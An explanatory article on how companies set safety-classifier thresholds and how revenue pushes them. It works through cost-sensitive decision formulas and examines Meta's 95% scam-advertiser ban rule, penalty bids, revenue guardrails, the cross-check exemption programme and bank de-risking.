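# How revenue shapes the thresholds of safety classifiers

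## How a threshold is set and who bears the errors

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores how likely a customer, transaction or request is to break a rule. Advertising platforms use these systems to look for scammers, banks to look for money launderers, and AI companies to look for users who want help with an attack. The company must choose a threshold, the score at or above which it acts, for example by banning an account, blocking a payment or reporting a customer to the authorities.

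A company that sets its threshold low enough to block customers on weak suspicion loses revenue from honest ones. If it waits for near certainty, it keeps that revenue but lets through more fraud and misuse, which mostly harm people outside the company. The arithmetic for weighing these effects comes from cost-sensitive classification, a branch of machine learning that treats some errors as worse than others, and is simple enough to do by hand.

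### From a score to a decision

A company might score each customer for fraud and ban everyone at or above a threshold. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | The customer is honest | The customer is a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| **The company bans** | False positive: the company loses a sale and the customer loses the service | True positive: the company gives up the fraudster's money and nobody gets hurt |
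| **The company serves** | True negative: the company earns its usual profit | False negative: the company keeps the fraudster's money and other people lose theirs |

Moving a given classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The payments company Stripe tells its users that blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but raises false positives, and that blocking fewer does the reverse. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, merchants who use its fraud tool, Radar, can choose "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" or "Maximize revenue". Before a merchant switches, Radar uses the last four months of payments to estimate how much fraud the new setting would stop and how many payments it would let through.

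Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of mistaken removals in December 2024 at one or two in ten. In early 2025, the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off the ones that erred most, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. Its mistakes in the United States fell by half. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. Because the two causes coincided, the figures indicate the direction of the trade-off more reliably than its size.

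A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once because it separates honest customers from fraudsters more cleanly, wherever the threshold lies. Meta's *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Results from wider use point the same way but are less clear. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with a fall in nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, when about 91% of Facebook removals were correct. A company still has to choose, by setting the threshold, whether to use such an improvement to ban fewer honest customers, catch more fraud or do some of both.

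### The company's rule

Let *p* be the probability that a customer is a fraudster. The company earns a profit *R* from an honest customer and *r* from a fraudulent one, who also pays for advertisements or fees. The fraudster does harm *H* to other people, and the company bears a share *s* of that harm through costs such as fines and lost users.

If the company serves the customer, it can expect (1 − *p*)*R* + *p*(*r* − *sH*). If it bans the customer, it gets nothing. A company that looks only to its own accounts therefore bans when

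*p*(*sH* − *r*) > (1 − *p*)*R*

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p\** = *R* / (*R* + *sH* − *r*)

This is a special case of a result that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision between two classes. The best threshold equals the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here a false positive costs the company *R* and a false negative costs it *sH* − *r*. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive is four times as costly as a false negative, so the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

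Now suppose that honest and fraudulent customers are equally profitable, at 1,000 each, and that each fraudster does 20,000 of harm.

| Share of the harm the company bears (*s*) | What a fraudster costs the company (*sH*) | Threshold for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 50% |
| about 5.3% | about 1,053 | 95% |
| 5% or less | 1,000 or less | never bans |

The classifier, the customers and the harm are the same in every row. In the 95% row, nineteen of every twenty customers who score just under the threshold are fraudsters. Those nineteen together do 380,000 of harm, of which the company bears about 20,000 and other people bear the remaining 360,000. The company also earns 20,000 from all twenty customers, so it is indifferent between serving them and banning them.

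The threshold is also very sensitive to the company's share when that share is small. Raising the share from 5.3% to 10% adds less than 1,000 to what each fraudster costs the company, but lowers the threshold from 95% to 50%.

The last row breaks a condition that Elkan treats as common sense, namely that a wrong label should always cost the decision-maker more than a right one. When letting fraudsters through costs no more than banning them, the cheapest policy is to let everyone through, however good the classifier is. In one of Elkan's examples, by contrast, a bank must cover fraud on its customers' cards itself. It gains $20 from stopping a fraud, loses $20 from annoying a legitimate customer and earns 2% on each good payment. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at just under 4%. This means it should refuse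 many large payments that are most likely legitimate.

Scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, now automates this step with a routine that picks the cut-off with the lowest "business cost". The user has to supply the costs, and any harm they leave out doesn't affect the result.

### What makes up the company's share

The legal benchmark is for a company to bear 100% of the harm it causes to strangers. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) gives the standard economic argument that liability should generally equal the harm. Firms then have reason to take appropriate care, and their prices reflect the full cost of what they sell, so customers buy the right amount.

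Fines and lawsuits often make the firm pay for less than the full harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives two reasons: the firm may be unable to pay for all the harm, and the victims may never sue. A penalty affects the threshold through its expected value, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If regulators impose a fine equal to the entire harm in one case out of ten, it adds only 10 percentage points to *s*, the share of the harm the firm bears.

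Contracts also change the share. According to Stripe, liability for fraud typically shifts from the merchant to the bank that issued the card once a payment has passed 3D Secure, an extra identity check at online checkout. The fraud does as much harm as before, but the merchant has lost most of its reason to refuse the sale. Card networks give merchants a reason to refuse risky sales by putting those with too much fraud into monitoring programmes, and Stripe designs its controls to keep merchants out of them. Because these programmes make the cost of fraud jump at a certain level, a constant *s* describes that cost only roughly.

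A firm can lose far more from damage to its reputation than from a fine, depending on who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced penalties between 2001 and 2011. Regulators at that time kept an investigation quiet until it was over and then published the finding and the fine together, so investors learned of both at once. The fall in market value was on average about nine times the fine. It occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed people who did not trade with the firm, as with money laundering. Armour and colleagues also found smaller reputational losses at larger firms.

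This is probably because customers and investors can take their business elsewhere, while strangers don't do business with the company. Users of a free social network fall between the two groups. They deal with the platform every day, and if they leave, it loses the revenue from the advertisements they would have seen, but the advertisers are the ones who pay. A user cheated by a scammer may also blame the scammer and stay.

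Employees' moral objections can affect a company through wages and recruitment. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) combines Swiss labour-market data with two laboratory experiments in which participants competed for jobs, some of which required a dishonest statement and reduced donations to good causes. Immoral work paid more, both in the laboratory and in the industries that people regard as immoral, so a harmful business bears some of the cost of its harm through higher salaries. But the work also attracted the people who minded it least, which weakens any pressure from inside the business. Once hired, however, workers in the immoral job gave up money to reduce its harm more often than workers in a comparable moral job gave up money to increase its benefit. This result doesn't fit the pattern well, and Schneider and colleagues offer only tentative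 explanations for it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes *p* as known, but a classifier produces a score, which a company can read as a probability only if it is calibrated. When scores are calibrated, about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 really are violations. Many classifiers' scores are not calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined nine guard models, which are AI models that screen the inputs and outputs of other AI models, on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their scores were markedly unreliable on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. If only 80% of the customers whom a classifier scores at 0.95 are fraudsters, a company that bans at 0.95 is applying a weaker standard of proof than it thinks.

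A company can correct miscalibrated scores by rescaling them against cases whose outcome it knows. Elkan notes that some simple classifiers produce scores far too close to 0 or 1 but still tend to rank cases correctly. The company can then search past data for the cut-off that matches the probability it wants. An outsider learns little from a company's threshold without knowing how its scores are calibrated.

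The rarity of fraud makes the problem worse. Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, because real fraud is too scarce to learn from easily. If they then use the scores unadjusted, they overstate the probability of fraud. Suppose that fraud makes up half of the training sample but only one in 1,000 real cases. By Elkan's correction for a change in the base rate, a score of 95% then corresponds to a real probability of about 1.9%.

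When violations are rare, many of the people flagged by even an accurate system are innocent. Stripe's *How we built it*, written around 2023, puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and the share of legitimate payments that Radar wrongly blocks at 0.1%. Out of a million payments, about 1,000 are fraudulent and Radar blocks about 1,000 good ones. If Radar caught every fraud, half of its blocks would still be wrong, and if it caught half of them, two thirds would be. The error rate also looks larger or smaller depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), mistaken removals that quarter made up about one in ten of all removals but fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted.

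Fraudsters also adapt to the threshold, although the formula treats them as a fixed population. Someone who can open many accounts can learn by trial and error which behaviour leads to a ban, and stay just short of it. Past scores then become a poor guide to future ones. Meta names scams and illicit drug sales as areas where its adversaries constantly change tactics, and Stripe reports a shift from ordinary stolen-card fraud towards rapid automated testing of card numbers. The threshold can be adjusted in response. Radar, for example, can lower a merchant's cut-off during an attack and restore it afterwards.

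Finally, the formula allows only two responses, but companies have other options. Radar sends medium-risk payments through an identity check instead of blocking them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for requiring a decision in every case, however uncertain, and proposes that the system abstain when a decision would be risky.

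In the earlier example, suppose the company can spend 50 to find out reliably whether a customer is honest. A company that bears all the harm should check everyone whose probability of fraud lies between about 0.3% and 95%. A company that bears a tenth of the harm should start checking only when that probability reaches 5%. If the company's share of the harm is 5.3%, the range disappears and it never gains by checking anyone. A low share of the harm therefore discourages both bans and the milder measures that would spare honest customers.

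### The case against over-blocking

False positives harm people, and the company's formula also undercounts that harm. It includes the profit the company loses on an honest customer but not the customer's own losses, such as a shop's ability to advertise or a family's ability to send money abroad. Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* that wrongful enforcement can erode trust and create frustration. Such errors can also increase by accident. A software bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

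Banking is the clearest case of revenue pushing a threshold too low. Banks sometimes close the accounts of an entire category of customers instead of assessing them one by one, which is called de-risking. In 2014, New Zealand's Kiwibank decided to drop all money-remittance providers whose business models did not fit its risk appetite, according to the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *International perspectives on de-risking*. The U.S. Treasury (2023) concluded that profitability is the primary factor in such decisions, and that it depends partly on the cost of anti-money-laundering controls. De-risking hampers remittances, keeps people out of the financial system and drives money into unregulated channels, according to *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023), a summary by ICBA, an American bankers' association.

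The formula predicts this behaviour. If the harm stays at 20,000 and the bank bears all of it, reducing the profit from an honest customer from 1,000 to 50 lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.3%. If compliance checks cost more than the account earns, as they do for poor customers and small charities, the bank does best to close every account in the category, however few of the customers are criminals.

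Counting the customer's loss can raise the right threshold a great deal. If a wrongful ban costs an honest customer 9,000, the company that bears all the harm and bans at 5% would instead ban at about 34% once it counted that loss. If the ban destroyed a business worth 360,000 to its owner, the threshold would be 95%, the same as for a company that bears 5.3% of the harm and ignores the customer's loss. A high threshold is therefore not in itself evidence of bad faith. Meta's rule of banning suspected scam advertisers only at 95% certainty could in principle come from either calculation, and only a record of which costs the company counted would show which one it used.

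## Meta's 95% rule for banning suspected scam advertisers

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all of its revenue from advertising. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that describe how the company decides which suspected scammers may keep buying ads. The report was part of a series by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, which the Pulitzer Prizes later honoured and reprinted in full. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

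### From a fraud score to an auction

Businesses compete in an online auction to advertise on Meta's platforms. Before the bidding, Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is engaged in fraud. Meta bans the advertiser if that probability is at least 95%. If it is lower but Meta still considers the advertiser a likely scammer, it lets the advertiser stay but charges more to win. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024 and described them in its documents as a centrepiece of its efforts against scams. Reuters did not report the size of the penalty or the score at which it begins. Meta had exempted ads bought through certain agencies from automatic removal.

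The score also depends on what Meta counts as fraud. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, Reuters reported. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and offers of 80% off a designer brand, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. A classifier trained on decisions like these will give such advertisers low scores, so Meta won't catch them at any sensible threshold.

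### How much Meta earned from scam ads

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that included illegal gambling and banned medical products. According to another document, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed its users 15 billion of these ads a day, so it earned roughly an eighth of a cent per ad shown.

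Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that it had counted many legitimate ads, but would not give Reuters a corrected figure. In February 2026, Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told an advertising conference in London that high-risk scams "might" bring in 3% to 4% of revenue, but stressed that Meta had not validated the number, according to Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads*. The share refers to 2024 and amounts to $5 billion to $7 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026).

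Amin's figure is therefore close to the $7 billion in Meta's documents. The disagreement is over the other $9 billion or so, which covers gambling, banned goods, less obvious scams and, by Meta's account, honest businesses.

### What a 95% threshold implies

Elkan's formula gives a best threshold of 95%, or 19/(19 + 1), when a false positive is 19 times as bad as a false negative. A company that bans only at 95% or above therefore treats one wrongful ban as equal to 19 missed scammers, if its scores are calibrated and its only alternative to a ban is to do nothing.

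Neither Reuters nor Stone said whether Meta's scores are calibrated, so it is unclear how heavily Meta weighs a wrongful ban against a missed scammer. If only 80% of the advertisers Meta scores at 95% are scammers, Meta is treating one wrongful ban as equal to four missed scammers, but if 99% are, the ratio is 99 to one.

Knowing the threshold also isn't enough to tell how much fraud gets through, which depends on how many advertisers fall just short of it. The numbers in this table are invented.

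| Fraud score | Advertisers | Scammers among them | Honest advertisers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 80% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 4,750 |

A company that bans at 95% catches 970 of the 4,420 scammers, or 22%. Lowering the threshold to 80% would catch 94% of them but ban 830 honest advertisers instead of 30. The choice between the two thresholds would hardly matter if almost all the scammers scored 97%. Meta's case seems closer to the table, since Reuters found that much of the fraud came from advertisers Meta's systems had already flagged as suspicious.

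Meta has reason to worry about false positives. Amin said the company's broad estimate had included legitimate businesses that "were doing things that scammers copied", such as offering deep discounts. The Singapore police also reported scams that offered deep discounts, so a classifier that relies on them will sometimes flag a legitimate clearance sale as fraud.

On the other hand, bad advertisers are far more common on Meta's platforms than fraudulent payments are at Stripe. An internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Low-quality products are not necessarily fraudulent, and Stone said that Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. But when violations are this common, a company can catch many more of them for each honest customer it bans by mistake.

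### How penalty bids work

Penalty bids prevent some of the harm that a missed scammer would otherwise do. This weakens the 19-to-one reading, which assumes that Meta does nothing about a suspect it doesn't ban. Another invented example shows how these bids work in an auction where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

Suppose a suspected scammer bids 10 and the only rival bids 4. Without a penalty, the scammer wins and pays 4. If Meta counts the scammer's bids at half their value, the bid of 10 counts as 5 and still wins, but the scammer pays 8, the bid needed to match the rival's 4. The next table adds two auctions in which the rival bids more.

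| Rival's bid | Without a penalty | With the scammer's bid of 10 counted at half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Scammer wins and pays 4 | Scammer wins and pays 8 |
| 6 | Scammer wins and pays 6 | Rival wins and pays 5 |
| 9 | Scammer wins and pays 9 | Rival wins and pays 5 |
| Meta's revenue | 19 | 18 |

The penalty cuts the number of scam ads from three to one and raises the average price of a scam ad from about 6.3 to 8. Meta's revenue from the scammer falls from 19 to 8, but Meta recovers most of the difference from the rivals. They pay 5 per ad because they still have to outbid the scammer, whose bid now counts at half its value. If Meta had banned the scammer, the price would have dropped to the next honest advertiser's bid.

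Meta's total revenue falls slightly here, but it could also rise. If there were four auctions and the rivals bid 2, 4, 6 and 8, the penalty would raise the total from 20 to 22.

The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against Meta in California, describes how Meta's real auction adds a "quality" value to each advertiser's bid. An advertiser who bids $2 for an ad with a quality value of $2 beats one who bids $3 for an ad with a quality value of $0.50. If Meta gives a suspected scam ad a low quality value, the scammer has to bid more to win, much as in the invented example. The county argues that scammers also drive up prices for honest advertisers just by taking part in the auction, which is why the rivals pay 5 in the table.

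Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive and so reduce scam advertising overall. Stone also said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, penalty bids did some good and did not increase Meta's revenue. Stone did not say how they compared with banning the same advertisers, the comparison that matters for the threshold. The Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a group of members of the US Congress, wrote to Meta asking for evidence that higher prices deter fraud effectively compared with more proactive methods.

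### What penalty bids do to the threshold

Suppose a penalty prevents 80% of the harm a scammer would do, and costs a wrongly suspected honest advertiser 20% of the business that a ban would destroy. Replacing the penalty with a ban then prevents the remaining 20% of the harm, but costs the honest advertiser the remaining 80% of that business. Under these assumptions, a company that bans at 95% treats one wrongful ban as equivalent to about five missed scammers, not 19.

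This argument works only if the penalty hurts scammers more than honest advertisers, and it might not. Scammers who take payment and ship nothing keep nearly all the money, so they can absorb a higher advertising price more easily than a shop with thin margins can. If the penalty mainly drives away honest advertisers who are under suspicion, the implied ratio is higher than 19 to one.

The penalty may also reduce harm by less than it reduces the number of scam ads. According to the documents, Meta's personalisation system shows people ads that match their interests, so people who click on one scam ad tend to see more of them. The remaining scam ads could therefore still reach many of the people most likely to fall for them.

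A penalty can remove the company's reason to ban anyone. In the earlier example, each customer brought in a profit of 1,000 and each fraudster did 20,000 of harm. A company that bore 10% of that harm banned at a 50% probability of fraud. Suppose a penalty halves the harm while higher prices keep the profit from each fraudster at 1,000. The company's share of the harm is then also 1,000, so it no longer loses money even on a customer it is sure is a fraudster.

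Something like this may have happened with Beijing Tengze Technology, a Chinese company that was one of Meta's top 200 advertisers worldwide. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices. Reuters reported that Meta responded by charging the company more. Uncertainty doesn't explain that choice well, because Meta had already concluded that most of the ads were deceptive. An advertiser is certainly doing harm if 60% of its ads are deceptive, whereas a fraud score of 60% means that it may well be honest.

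Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze, but did not say when. According to Chinese business records, the company shut down in early 2025. When Reuters looked for its headquarters, it found that the listed address did not exist.

### How many strikes an advertiser gets

Meta also counts how often it has flagged an advertiser. According to a 2024 document, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times. Some bigger spenders, called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. The Wall Street Journal, which the County of Santa Clara cites, reported that the threshold ranged from eight to 32 automated strikes, or from four to 16 when Meta's employees had raised the problem.

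A limit of eight flags can be compatible with a 95% standard of proof. Suppose that 1% of advertisers are scammers and that a scammer is four times as likely as an honest advertiser to receive each flag. If the flags are independent, five of them raise the probability of fraud to about 91%, and six raise it to about 98%. Flags on near-identical ads are not independent, because the same mistake can produce several of them, so a cautious company might wait for a few more.

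A limit of 500 strikes is much harder to justify in this way. The best defence is that large advertisers run more ads and therefore attract more mistaken flags. If Meta's systems wrongly flagged one ad in 200, an honest business with 100,000 ads would collect 500 strikes. But Meta could allow for this by looking at the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, recommends a similar test for the agencies that sell Meta's ads. He says Meta can drop an agency if its violation rate stays above a set level.

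An advertiser's high spending is a weaker reason for leniency. A company loses more when it wrongly bans a big spender, which by itself would raise the threshold, but a fraudster who spends more also reaches more people and does more harm. If profit and harm both grow in proportion to spending, spending cancels out of the formula and the threshold should be the same for large and small accounts.

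Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in a combined $67 million a month. An employee tried to draw attention to the worst offenders with a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. When Reuters checked five accounts from one report more than six months later, two were still active. Meta took them down after Reuters pointed them out.

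### The revenue guardrail

For the first half of 2025, Meta told its team vetting suspicious advertisers to keep the revenue lost through its work below 0.15% of the company's total, according to a February 2025 document. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote. "We have specific revenue guardrails." The manager noted that the limit covered revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake. Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

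A budget like this sets a threshold even if nobody chooses one. A team that wants to make the fewest mistakes first bans the advertisers it is most certain are scammers, then works down the list until it has used up the budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that advertisers scored at 99% bring in $60 million in half a year, those at 97% another $75 million and those at 95% another $90 million. Banning the first two groups costs $135 million, which is the whole budget. The team never reaches the advertisers at 95%, so the 95% rule has no effect.

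If fraud increases, the effective threshold goes up. Suppose revenue from advertisers scored at 99% grows from $60 million to $135 million. The team now has to stop at 99% and can no longer ban advertisers scored at 97%. A better classifier could also raise the threshold, because it would give more scammers high scores. The threshold in Elkan's formula, by contrast, depends on the costs of the two errors and not on the number of scammers.

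The budget also affects which scammers the team pursues. Banning one scammer who spends $10 million uses as much of the budget as banning a hundred who spend $100,000 each. A team that wants to ban as many scammers as it can will therefore ban the biggest spenders last.

How tight the budget was depends on how Meta counted losses. The $7 billion estimate implies about $3.5 billion from high-risk scam ads in half a year, and $135 million is roughly 4% of that. But when Meta removes an advertiser, it can sell the space to the next bidder, so it loses less than the advertiser was paying. The four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 would have brought in $135 million in about two months. Their removal suggests that Meta subtracted resale revenue from its losses or, as Stone said, that the limit was not a hard one. The manager's warning suggests that the team still felt bound by it.

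There is a reasonable case for a guardrail, because a faulty classifier update could block thousands of honest businesses within hours, and a sudden drop in revenue is a quick sign of such an error. But that only requires a limit on revenue lost from honest advertisers. Meta also included revenue from scammers, so correctly banning a scammer counted toward the limit in the same way as mistakenly banning an honest business.

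The County of Santa Clara goes further and alleges that Meta can raise the 95% threshold to smooth its earnings or hit revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. The documents described by Reuters show that Meta considered revenue when it limited enforcement, but not that it moved the threshold to meet an earnings target.

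### Targets for reducing scam revenue

Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from ads for scams, banned goods and illegal gambling. In October 2024, executives presented the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with what they called a moderate approach to scam enforcement, and after the meeting they set targets for the reduction. Meta put the share at 10.1% for 2024 and wanted it to fall to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. One reason for the gradual pace, according to a 2025 document, was concern that abrupt reductions in scam revenue could affect the company's business projections.

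The County of Santa Clara points out that Meta could meet the targets by growing, because they are shares of revenue. Meta's revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. The last two rows of this table assume that revenue keeps growing by about 22% a year.

| Year | Total revenue | Target share | Revenue from prohibited ads at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $164.5 billion | 10.1% (estimate) | $16.6 billion |
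| 2025 | $201 billion | 7.3% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $246 billion (assumed) | 6% | $14.7 billion |
| 2027 | $300 billion (assumed) | 5.8% | $17.4 billion |

On these assumptions, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from prohibited ads in 2027 than it did in 2024. With slower growth, the targets would allow less revenue from these ads. According to Lazarus, Stone later said that Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud and scams, but gave no new percentages.

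### Results so far

Meta's main evidence of progress is that users report fewer scam ads. In November 2025, Stone said that reports had fallen by 58% worldwide over 18 months. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much this decline shows, given how Meta has handled reports in the past. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. People who get no response may stop reporting. But those figures are for messages, not ads, so they don't show that ad reports fell for this reason.

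Meta also reports that it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. That total doesn't measure how many scam ads remained, and it could rise because Meta was catching a larger share or because scammers were posting more. Prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks the rules, would be a better measure. Meta already publishes it for nudity and violent content, but Platformer notes that no platform publishes it for scams.

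In December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta, concluding that the risk from scam ads had "remained largely unchanged" (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

Meta does not appear to have announced any change to the 95% rule. It has put more emphasis on identity checks and wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026).

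In February 2026, the National Consumers League (2026) and 13 other groups asked Meta to lower the threshold and to suspend, quarantine or investigate advertisers who posed a moderate risk of fraud instead of charging them more. In the invented example of 10,000 advertisers, banning everyone scored at 80% would remove 800 honest advertisers along with 3,200 scammers. If Meta instead held back the ads of all 4,000 until it had investigated them, the honest advertisers would lose some time but could keep their accounts.

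## Facebook accounts exempted from automatic removal

Meta's higher strike limits for big spenders let it keep one official threshold while applying it more leniently to valuable customers. Meta has gone further for some users and advertisers by stopping its automated systems from acting against them until a person has confirmed the decision. It has done this for prominent users of Facebook and Instagram, under a programme called cross-check, and for advertisers who buy through its main agencies in China. The suspect post or ad normally stayed up while it waited for review.

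### Cross-check and the Haugen documents

Meta, then named Facebook, started a program called cross-check in 2013. Meta usually removed posts that its systems flagged, but it left up flagged posts by users on a cross-check list and queued them for human review.

The Wall Street Journal described the cross-check programme in September 2021, using internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen. The programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, and most of the posts it flagged were never reviewed afterwards, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*. A 2019 internal review called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and "a breach of trust", as quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. Stone replied for Meta that there were not "two systems of justice" and that cross-check was "an attempted safeguard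 against mistakes", NDTV reported.

Facebook had told its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. The Board publicly rebuked the company for this, according to *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program* (Hou, 2021). Meta had already asked the Board how to choose which accounts to protect in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, a post by its head of global affairs (Clegg, 2021).

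The lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, on 16 October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. That is about a ninth of the Journal's figure for 2020. Most employees could add accounts to the lists until September 2020, when Meta restricted this to a designated group. That change may explain part of the difference, and the two figures may also count different things.

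### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) describes a queue in which a post by a listed account could go through up to five reviews, counting the first flag. If any reviewer found that the post broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up. Only the third or a later review could lead to removal.

This procedure raises the standard of proof even if every reviewer applies the same rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer clears 10% of violating posts and condemns 20% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

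| Reviews after the first flag | Flagged violating posts that stay up for good | Flagged harmless posts that Meta removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Two | 19% | 4% |
| Four | 34% | about 0.2% |

The extra reviews prevent the removal of nearly all the harmless posts but also let a third of the violating ones through. A company could get a similar result by raising its threshold for listed accounts.

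The reviews were also slow. Meta told the Board that it took more than five days on average to reach a final decision, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta also said that posts get most of their views when they are new, so the posts it eventually removed had probably already done most of their harm.

In one case, the Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted a video showing intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed online for more than a day and drew 56 million views, according to an internal review quoted by the Guardian. Meta blamed the delay in removing it on a backlog.

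Meta told the Oversight Board that its cross-check programme protected people such as journalists in conflict zones, whose posts its systems often remove by mistake. The Board concluded that the programme "appears to be more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns". A business could qualify for the list by spending a certain amount on Meta's apps. Meta also ranked accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to handle a complaint about a mistake. It had no comparable system for finding the journalists and human rights defenders who needed protection.

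The Board also pointed out that the United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. Meta earned about three times as much per user there as in Europe and 12 times as much as in Asia-Pacific. This is weaker evidence, because those two countries may have more people with large international followings. The Board couldn't check, because Meta cited privacy law and refused to tell it whose accounts were listed. But Meta itself says the programme includes high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue".

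### What Meta accepted

The Board made 32 recommendations. In March 2023, Meta updated Clegg's post to say that it would carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five.

In its detailed response, Meta promised to clear the backlog and agreed not to delay all action on potentially severe violations. It said it already removed some posts of "extremely high severity" before the extra review. It agreed only in part to separate accounts protected for business reasons from those protected for human rights reasons, because some accounts belong in both groups. Meta refused to label protected accounts publicly, arguing that labels would make them targets for hackers and people trying to exploit the system.

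Meta had already extended a second form of cross-check to all users. An algorithm looks for posts that were probably flagged by mistake, or for which a mistake would have serious consequences. The account's identity still affects the ranking, and Meta still keeps its lists of exempted accounts.

### Protected ad agencies in China

China blocks its citizens from using Facebook and Instagram, but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. About 19% of the 2024 revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, according to internal documents seen by Reuters.

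Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. When its systems flag an ad from one of these agencies' accounts, Meta leaves it running until a human reviews it. Meta's staff called this "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". If the reviewers are busy, the review can take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay was long enough "for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

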